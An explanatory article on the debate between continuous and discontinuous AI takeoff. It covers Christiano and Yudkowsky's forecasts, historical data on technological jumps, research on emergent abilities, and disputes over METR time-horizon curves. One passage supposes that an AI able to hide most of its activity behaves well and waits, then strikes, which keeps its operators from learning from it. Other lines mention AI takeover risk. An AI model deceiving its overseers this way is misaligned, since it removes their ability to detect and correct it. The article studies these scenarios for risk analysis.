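# Continuous and discontinuous AI takeoff, and why bets have not settled the disagreement

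## The two views and where the dispute came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about the *takeoff*, the transition from AI with limited effects on the world to AI far beyond human ability. The continuous view (gradualism, or "slow takeoff") is that weaker systems will already have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrive. The discontinuous view ("fast" or "hard" takeoff) is that the decisive gain in ability will come as a sharp break, with comparatively small effects beforehand.

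Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the continuous view. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the discontinuous view, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was warning about superhuman AI long before chatbots existed. The two have tried to bet on their disagreement and found it surprisingly hard. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, both men expect steady growth for now, and the worlds they predict "look the same until you are dead".

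### From Good to the 2021 conversations

Both views descend from an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The loop can start well below human level. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, illustrates this with round numbers, in which a programming assistant might do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, later systems might do 2, 5 or 50 percent, and a system that can do anything humans do would by definition do all of it. Good's argument leaves open what the world looks like while the loop gets stronger, and the later dispute is largely about that.

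In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected something like the industrial revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over decades, with no single moment when industrialization happened. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes his version of gradualism less relevant than it was.

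Christiano took over the gradualist side in February 2018 with the essay *Takeoff speeds*. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called the disagreement important and admitted that he did not really understand the fast view. Replies followed over the next three years. *AI takeoff*, an index of posts on the subject, lists contributions by Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and Sammy Martin, among others.

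Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed takeoff on a Discord server on 14 September 2021, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, which also briefly defines "soft" and "hard" takeoff. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), opens with Yudkowsky's running commentary on the 2018 essay, much of it exasperated, and continues with about two hours of direct exchange. They spent most of that time trying to find where their forecasts differed, and they ended the night without agreeing on a bet. Some months later they agreed on one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

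The debate moved some onlookers toward Yudkowsky's view. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their estimate for Christiano's formulation by about 4 percent after the debate, and it stood at 69 percent in the spring of 2022. In an informal survey with a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7. These people were presumably responding to the arguments, since the debate produced no new measurements.

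### What each of them claims

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He argues that this AI will be nearly as useful, so it will bring almost as much military power and almost as fast growth. In economic terms, he expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

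In the 2021 exchange, Christiano described the progression he expected in more detail. Bad coding assistants are replaced by slightly better ones. At some point AI doubles the pace of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. By then investment runs into the trillions of dollars, and Google and its peers make up roughly 10 to 20 percent of the US economy. Whatever the last and most dangerous system can do, an earlier one could already do more slowly. Christiano argued that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system from years before could have done so in a month, and would therefore have done so first.

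Yudkowsky partly accepts the first step, since anyone who looks back over a technology's history will find precursors somewhere. He denies that the second step follows, because a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have had less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. As he puts it, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." He thinks the decisive system will differ in kind from earlier ones, as the first self-sustaining nuclear pile differed from a pile that fell just short. He also thinks it may well be an unusual prototype from a part of the field where few others have invested.

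Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree even on how to describe the fast scenario. Christiano had written that its believers expect economic growth to accelerate from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without first spending time at 30 percent. Yudkowsky answered that in his main forecast, growth stays at about 5 percent a year and then everyone dies within seconds, so no statistician ever records growth of 3,000 percent. He expects regulation to hold back useful AI products in the meantime. He gave the example of a company that has the technology for a true self-driving car but is still a few years from winning approval to sell it when the world ends.

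Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to speed up its own development, and both expect growth to eventually go far beyond historical experience, whether or not humans survive. Both also take seriously the possibility that AI kills people on a vast scale. Their dispute is therefore not between an optimist and a pessimist, or between a believer in powerful AI and a doubter. In 2021, Yudkowsky remarked that it might be of some tiny use if Christiano declared him right six months before the end, and Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months.

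Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky is certain. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading advocate of the gradual view, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He thought a hard takeoff would become very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or could not, and then one day started. Yudkowsky did not give a probability. He called it "massively overdetermined" that no four-year doubling would come first, but he could not rule out that powerful AI would come from small improvements along a well-explored, heavily funded path. He also said that AI-driven growth of 10 percent in a year would look to him like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true. A single observation will therefore seldom refute either view, though it can shift the odds between them.

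### Date, duration and jumps

The words "slow" and "fast" have caused a good deal of confusion because they seem to describe how soon powerful AI will arrive. The arrival date, the length of the transition, and whether the transition contains a jump are three separate questions. Someone can expect powerful AI in 2060 with a jump, or next year without one.

Christiano played on the ambiguity of "slow" when he wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky thought this disingenuous. He said the impact comes sooner relative to superintelligence, but people who hold the slow view usually expect superintelligence later, so measured from 2021 the impact would come later too. Christiano's slow takeoff is also fast by any ordinary standard, since one of its milder stages has the world economy doubling in four years. A comment on the forum post *Why I take short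 timelines seriously* proposes calling the "slow" takeoff fast and the "fast" one discontinuous.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, shows how takeoff can be continuous even if superintelligence arrives soon. It places a superhuman programmer, an AI able to replace human AI researchers, and superintelligence within months of one another in 2027. Each stage speeds up the research that leads to the next, so the transition is very short, but it still goes through intermediate systems.

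The questions are separate, but their answers affect one another. Even on Christiano's account, a very early date is some evidence for a jump. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if "all hell" broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant machines rebuilding the solar system, rather than a world that merely felt crazy, an underlying assumption of his forecast would have failed and he would not have much confidence in the rest. His gradualism assumes a large industry that has had time to try the obvious improvements. He added that his view comes closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumps from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

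In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace much apparent disagreement among forecasters to a mix-up of three targets: technical capability, the deployment of AI, and the transformation of society. They also find that people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so better definitions would not end the argument.

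### What turns on the answer

The dispute matters in practice because a gradual takeoff would let people learn more before dangerous systems exist. If AI's effects build up gradually, people will see the transformation under way, can test systems slightly below human level, and can get governments involved, although many companies and states will influence the outcome and none will control it. If the change is sudden, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away on the day it arrives. Safety methods would have to work the first time, and whoever has the first such system could gain a lead that nobody else can close. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the slower the takeoff a person expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on perfecting every technical detail in advance.

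Neither path is clearly safer. People who place hope in a gradual takeoff expect early failures to resemble later ones, which Yudkowsky disputes. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide all of it has a reason to strike, so operators learn little about the stronger system by watching the weaker one behave. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, another forum post, argues that a project with one visible threshold, such as the first test of a nuclear bomb, invites a clear argument about whether to cross it, whereas researchers may take a hundred small steps without weighing the danger of each. By its own account, the post generalizes from very few examples. A gradual takeoff may not prevent a decisive lead either. Kokotajlo's 2019 contribution to the debate is titled "Soft takeoff can still lead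 to decisive strategic advantage".

### Where the two stood in 2026

Christiano's timeline has shortened considerably. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which he put at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. He thought full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. If the feedback loop is then strong enough, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

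By November he sounded even more alarmed. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in a public lecture in Toronto the same month, he pointed to a surge of AI-driven advances in mathematics during October and asked what would happen if machine learning research had a similar surge.

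It is harder to tell whether Christiano has changed his mind about the shape of the takeoff. In his September statement he describes the same loop as in 2018 and 2021, and he gives no new odds on a jump. AI could still pass through every intermediate level of ability during six months of very rapid progress. But that would hardly leave time for the world economy to double over four years first, since in 2022 it was taking about 25 years to double. If superintelligence did arrive within the year and output then exploded, his economic test would probably count it as a fast takeoff. This is an inference from his numbers, and he does not draw it in the September statement.

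The recent evidence about Yudkowsky's view is second-hand. Early in 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* listed him among those who still fear that researchers will not have enough time to learn from their mistakes before human-level AI arrives, which suggests his view has not changed. The same article reports that others have grown calmer. In it, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that no new model will give its owner a decisive lead, because such models cost so much, improve rather slowly during training, and have so far followed one another very smoothly. Yudkowsky had already answered the last point in the earlier debate, saying that trend lines may stay smooth even as the world ends, and that nobody knows where on those lines the jump in real effects lies. That reply is consistent, but the smoother the record looks in retrospect, the less support he can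 draw from the game-playing and language models he cited in 2021 as sharp surprises that had caught gradualists out.

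## What counts as a discontinuity

In 2021, Yudkowsky's main examples of sharp surprises were AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Christiano thought neither was far off trend. The two mostly agreed about what the programs could do but had different measures of progress in mind. To judge who was right about a jump, we need to know what jumped, which forecast it beat, and how big a gap counts. Some people in this debate look at world output, while others count years of progress, look for a bend in the trend line, or measure one developer's lead over the next.

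### World output

Christiano's economic test asks whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means an annual growth rate g such that

$$(1+g)^4 = 2, \qquad g = 2^{1/4} - 1 \approx 0.19,$$

or about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent today. He expects the same order one step earlier, with an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) before a two-year doubling (41 percent). So he is claiming that the world economy will spend years at growth rates it has never had before it reaches 100 percent.

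AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, presents this alongside an older scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. An eighteen-month transition from ordinary growth to superintelligence would be moderate by Bostrom's definition but almost certainly fast by Christiano's.

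Economic output can also lag far behind the technology. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI grows faster than the rest of the economy from a small base and eventually overtakes it. AI then has no major effect on the economy until it is close to transformative, so the takeoff is slow in technology and fast in GDP. A commenter replied that output would still double over four years before it first doubled within one year, assuming that AI is a perfect substitute for human work and its output triples every year. Total output is then AI output plus human output. It first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. In the four years before that, AI grows from almost nothing to parity, which nearly doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output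 carries it past double.

The order flips if AI output grows tenfold a year instead. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output (the total goes from 1.125 units to 2.25), and AI growth over the previous four years has added only about 12 percent to the total. Both paths are smooth exponentials, and Christiano's test separates them at roughly threefold growth a year. His definition therefore measures speed and bears only indirectly on jumps.

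The test can also miss a real jump. If AI makes half of all goods vastly cheaper but barely changes the price of the rest, measured output will be almost the same whether the first half became ten times cheaper or ten thousand times cheaper. And if the world ends as abruptly as Yudkowsky expects, output never doubles in a year in the ordinary sense. He was willing to apply the test only if an AI converting the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

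### Years of progress at the old rate

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals a hundred years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years, so the jump is 95 years. A jump of more than 10 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of more than 100 years is a large one. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it reaches the new point.

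What counts as a discontinuity depends heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the power of explosives per unit of weight, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years, then jumped to around 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons. If the earlier trend was exponential, power doubled twice in those thousand years and nuclear weapons added another eleven doublings. On these rounded numbers, that is some 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate (AI Impacts, with the full data, gets about 7,000). The same jump is worth three million years of progress if the earlier trend was linear.

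Everyone would call the bomb a jump either way, but the steamship *Great Eastern* is a harder case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising and which goes to infinity at a finite date. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The choice of trend also matters for the economy as a whole. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a forum essay, points out that world GDP over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, so a burst of growth far above a 3 percent trend might still fit the longer one.

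A trend's growth rate can also change sharply without a jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year before jet-propelled cars, and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards. The records came so close together that AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the average rate for the whole series. People who define a discontinuity as a sharp change of slope would count this as one of the clearest examples in the collection. But in fourteen of the fifteen trends where Grace found a relatively sharp change in growth rate, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is evidence that more fast progress will follow.

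### The historical record

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them over a hundred. Most of these came from noisy or sparse data. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
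- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, which works at much higher temperatures than its predecessors

Four of the ten concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and Grace's account of the 1919 flight shows why. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed the best ocean liners reached six years later. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been six years ahead of the trend, too little to count. But aircraft couldn't yet fly that far, so they got faster year by year without changing the transatlantic record. When their range finally reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, the record rose by several years' worth of gains at once. The ballistic missile followed the same pattern,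 and Grace thinks an observer could have predicted its jump by watching rockets get faster while their range was still too short to cross the Atlantic.

This poses problems for both camps. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that steady technical progress can produce a sudden practical effect, but it also suggests that people could anticipate the effect if they tracked the right precursor and knew where the threshold was. For intelligence, nobody knows where the threshold is or whether there is a single one.

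The number of discontinuities found also depends heavily on the kind of measure. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the purpose of the work, such as cotton cleaned per worker. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun fits this pattern. It threw shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was around one mile, but it was a poor weapon. The pattern supports Christiano's 2018 argument that neglected qualities of a technology can change very quickly, while those people are paying to improve tend to change gradually. Nuclear weapons complicate the argument because they transformed warfare after a leap in energy per unit of weight, even though they were not clearly cheaper per unit of destruction.

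None of this gives an unbiased base rate, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Its methods page (AI Impacts, 2019) reports that the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from public appeals on Facebook and Quora. Discover magazine reported that the project was offering $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. But it may also have missed some jumps, because it followed certain trends for only part of their history.

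Even the upper bound depends on the question. A trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large robust jump, which sounds negligible. But such jumps contributed about 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. For takeoff the second number seems more relevant, since the worry is whether the decisive level of ability will arrive in a jump, in whatever year that happens. Nuño Sempere tried to survey technologies without hunting for jumps first and arrived at a discontinuity rate of 24 percent. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that the starting estimate for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 percent. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the project says it has seen no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, though it considers the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,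 is AI that can match people across the board.)

Only two of the trends concerned AI directly, and neither contained a ten-year jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people remember as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of trend in the ImageNet contest, which had just two years of earlier results for comparison. A ten-year threshold also seems too high for a field that moves this quickly. If takeoff lasts two years, a jump worth three years of progress could determine the outcome and still fall below the threshold.

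### A task with fifty steps

Smooth improvement can look like a leap even when nobody has misread the trend. Suppose a task has fifty steps, an error at any step ruins the result, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. The table gives the success rate for tasks of three lengths.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
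|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | about 0% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Each row of the table shows the same system making fewer mistakes per step, with no sudden jump. Someone who tests it on five-step tasks sees steady progress. Someone who tests it on fifty-step tasks and scores them all-or-nothing sees it go from useless to decent as per-step accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.99. With 500 steps, the apparent leap comes even later.

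The leap is real to a customer who needs all fifty steps done correctly, because the system is almost useless to them at 0.90 and a good deal more useful at 0.99. If we care whether an AI can complete a long research project, or a crime that takes many steps, then the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. But the example also shows that the leap needn't involve any sudden change inside the system, and that someone who measured accuracy per step could have anticipated it.

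### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had this argument about language models in 2022 and 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance after that. Multi-step reasoning was one example. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these sudden jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they plotted smoother measures, such as the probability a model assigns to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), most of the jumps became gradual improvements.

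*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mechanism in its simplest form. Let a hidden score grow with scale s as

$$z_s = a \log s + b,$$

and let the benchmark record a pass whenever z exceeds some threshold τ. The reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point, while the score underneath has no break anywhere.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for some genuine discontinuities and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models. Later work has found several candidates.

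In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models' exam performance with their loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text during training. They tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the results by ordinary accuracy and by two continuous measures: the probability assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities. All three began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, so changing the metric did not remove the tipping point. This is strictly a bend, where a flat line starts to rise. It therefore counts as a discontinuity for people who define one by a change in slope, but not necessarily for those who measure it in years. Du and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from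 weaker models cannot predict every ability of stronger ones.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and denies that the claimed abilities "evaporated". It lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, where it finds breaks even under continuous metrics. It also objects to the numerical cut-off that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as emergent. Four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of 8.5 (the total gain of 85 points divided by the median gain of 10). This falls below the cut-off, even though the last gain, 70 points, is far larger than the others. The objection is a good one, because even if the task were a fifty-step chain, the error rate per step would have gone from 5.8 to 4.5 to 3.2 and then to 0.2 percent, so the arithmetic in the table above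 would not explain the jump.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models to add numbers and varied only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. When the models were tested on longer sums than they had trained on, their results fell into two clusters. To check whether exact-match scoring had produced the clusters, the paper also measured each model's worst loss on any single token, which varies continuously, and the clusters remained. Chance therefore partly determines which models acquire the skill. The average over many training runs could rise gradually with scale even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. Laboratories can afford very few runs at the largest scale, so they would see individual results rather than the gradual average.

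A steep benchmark curve is weak evidence of a break in the underlying ability, and a smooth loss curve is weak evidence against one. The experiments that did find breaks used small models or school-style tests, so they fall far short of showing that general intelligence arrives at a threshold. Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that averaging over dozens of benchmarks gives much clearer trends than any single task, so a composite index of AI ability will tend to look smoother than the abilities it combines.

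### AlphaGo and GPT-3

Christiano proposed judging AlphaGo by how quickly Elo ratings, which score players by their results against one another, had risen over time or with research spending. He expected that graph to be consistent with continuous progress, but admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. He said that individual programmers had set the record in Go until a large laboratory took an interest, and that the resulting jump was worth perhaps a few years of progress. By that estimate, AlphaGo falls short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, though it looks like one when judged by one developer's lead over the rest. AlphaGo had no noticeable effect on world output. According to Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts considered Go an especially important case to check, with ratings adjusted for hardware. AI Impacts' main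 study doesn't include Go, so the best historical data lacks the discontinuous side's favourite example.

Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. His colleague Nate Soares, quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, made a related point about AlphaZero, a successor that learned from games against itself. DeepMind had rebuilt the earlier design, and the new system improved much faster, though nobody claims that its ability leapt during training. Soares expects something similar from general AI, where a new system might overtake all human knowledge in an afternoon shortly after it first works.

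In her reply, Katja Grace uses "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the system before it. A leap during a single training run counts only if the finished system is also far better than its predecessor. By that standard, much of the emergence research is irrelevant. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* finds that several continuous measures of a model's output shift together partway through training. This is relevant to how networks learn, but it does not show that the next model a company releases will be far ahead of the last. Soares's steeper curve would count, because the new system ends up well above the old one. He and Grace agree on what a discontinuity would look like but disagree about how often one happens.

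Unlike with AlphaGo, the smooth graph already existed before GPT-3. GPT-3 predicted text about as well as the trend from earlier models implied, or slightly better. Christiano said that GPT-3 felt much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Critics of this defence replied that hardly anyone cares about prediction error for its own sake, and that people were impressed because GPT-3 could do things GPT-2 could not. In arithmetic, one step up in scale took the models roughly halfway up the performance curve. Although GPT-3 was on the same loss curve as GPT-2, nobody could use that curve to predict which skills would appear, or when. The critics would have accepted a smooth trend in the ability to take over the world as the baseline, but that ability has no equivalent of an Elo rating.

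This seems to me the strongest objection to gradualism based on loss curves, but Christiano offered to forecast things people do care about instead of resting his case on those curves. In 2021 he guessed that machine translation was worth something like $100 million a year and would grow more like twofold than tenfold annually. He suggested that AI coding assistants would start below $10 million a year in value and double every year. For automated theorem-proving, he planned to draw roughly straight lines through the scores on existing benchmarks. Each of these forecasts can be publicly shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky complained that after the fact someone can always find a graph on which events form a straight line. That complaint does not apply to a graph Christiano picks beforehand, but it still applies to abilities for which nobody has a graph yet.

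### Fast without a jump

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* asks readers to separate a discontinuous takeoff from one that is merely very fast. Christiano's own picture can be pushed far enough to show the difference. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles in 12 months, doubles again in 6, again in 3, and so on. After t months its level, relative to the start, is

$$L(t) = \frac{24}{24 - t}.$$

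The formula gives 2 at month 12, 4 at month 18, 8 at month 21 and 32 about a week into the final month. It reaches infinity at month 24, so a real process would have to level off before then. Until it levels off, it passes through every intermediate value.

This curve is almost certainly a fast takeoff on Christiano's economic test and a moderate one on Bostrom's scale. AI Impacts' method gives different answers depending on the trend one assumes. The curve is never ahead of a hyperbolic trend, but it gets ten years ahead of steady yearly doubling only when it reaches about 4,000 times its starting level, about four hours before the formula breaks down. How often the curve is measured also matters. Weekly figures would show a gradual acceleration, while yearly figures would show 1, then 2, then a value too large to plot.

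The philosopher Ben Garfinkel distinguishes "sudden emergence", in which mostly inconsequential systems give way abruptly to transformative ones, from an "explosive aftermath" once such systems exist. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry on the term, notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean. The path above contains no sudden emergence, but its last few months are explosive.

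This curve also produces a large lead. A second developer on the same curve, three months behind, has half the leader's level at month 21. Ten weeks later, it has a fifth of what the leader has by then. Anyone who defines a discontinuity by the gap between competitors would find one here, even though neither developer's curve has a break.

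## How one trend can support two different endings

In 2021 Yudkowsky offered an explanation of why he and Christiano could find so little to bet on. He described his forecast as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Christiano forecasts smooth growth toward the same end, and in the meantime both men extrapolate straight lines. In the transcript of a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano similarly said that each of them expects AI to look like other technologies in the near term, and then follows that process to what he sees as its natural endpoint.

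Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which technologies to compare AI with. Christiano listed early computers, trains, solar panels and genome sequencing. He thought Yudkowsky was in effect comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which seemed to him the outer limit of what was plausible. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was as good a comparison as the bomb. He thinks of AGI as an invention that somebody gets working, while Christiano thinks of it as an industry whose products improve through the work of many firms. Christiano accepted that description and argued that inventions rarely matter much until they have become industries. Aeroplanes had to get far better than the Wright Flyer before they were important, and they attracted more people and money as they improved.

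Yudkowsky has his own reason to expect steady economic growth until late in AI's development. World output is the sum of many products, most of which pass through several stages of production, so a great improvement at one stage tends to run into a bottleneck at the next. He guessed that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much. On his view, AI has a large effect on output only when it can bypass the existing economy altogether. A year of ordinary growth is therefore consistent with his view, and also with Christiano's if it comes early enough. Christiano complained that he could not get a single short-term prediction from Yudkowsky in which AI already looked different from other technologies.

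### Two curves with nearly the same first year

A small example shows how little the early data may reveal. Suppose two AI systems can each complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour. On the steady curve, that length doubles every 4 months. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling also takes 4 months, but each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first n doublings on the accelerating curve take

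$$t = 4\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 40\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months.}$$

However many doublings we add, the total never exceeds 40 months, so the curve goes to infinity at month 40.

| Month | Steady curve | Accelerating curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 10.5 hours | 1.3 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 415 hours | 6.5 |
| 30 | 181 hours | 9,100 hours | 50 |
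| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours | 7,400 |

At month 36 the steady curve has reached about three months of full-time work, and the accelerating curve about 1,900 years of it.

The example shows only that the same early data can fit different endings. It doesn't support a discontinuity, because both curves are continuous. The curves also don't represent the two men's opposing views, since Christiano expects doublings to get shorter once AI does most of the research.

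Even the 12-month ratio of 1.3 overstates how easy it would be to tell the curves apart, because it depends on knowing the initial doubling time. A forecaster who saw only the first year of the accelerating curve would probably fit a steady curve with a doubling time of about 3.5 months. If she matched the two curves at the start and end of the year, they would differ by at most 11 percent in between. If she did the same with two years of data, the largest gap would be about a factor of two.

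Real measurements are noisier than that. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Its first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is more than four times the central estimate. A gap of 1.3 would fall well within that interval, and a gap of 6.5 would be hard to establish from one model. But some of the error comes from the choice of tasks and shifts the estimates for different models in the same direction, so the slope of the trend is better known than any single point on it.

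### The dispute over METR's curve

Forecasters had this argument over *AI 2027*. Two members of its team, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, built a model to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In the simpler of their two methods, they projected METR's 80 percent time horizon forward until it reached the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of work, and Jurkovic chose six weeks. Each gave roughly 40 percent probability to a constant doubling time and another 40 percent to each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

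*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, criticizes this model at length. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite at T₀/α, whatever its starting value. With a 4.5-month first doubling and a 10 percent reduction, that happens after 45 months. Even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the required one a trillion years, the model would still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting value in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, those would take more than 13 years. The most likely arrival date in the simulation was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

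The critique also repeats the example above with real data, using the 11 data points METR had at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and the two fit almost equally well. One curve used the team's own formula, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4 percent shorter than the last, and it reaches infinity before 2030. The other accelerates more gently and gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

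The data did not settle which curve was right, so the argument turned to reasons for expecting one or the other. The *AI 2027* team had suggested that long tasks differ from one another less than short tasks do. A person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one, but may need more to go from one-day projects to two-day ones. The team guessed that going from one week to one year might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. This is consistent with each doubling being 10% easier than the last, since each step is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. titotal doubted the premise, especially for language models, which learn from examples. Amateurs can often get through a week's work using the many tutorials available, but a year-long project usually needs somebody with years of experience.

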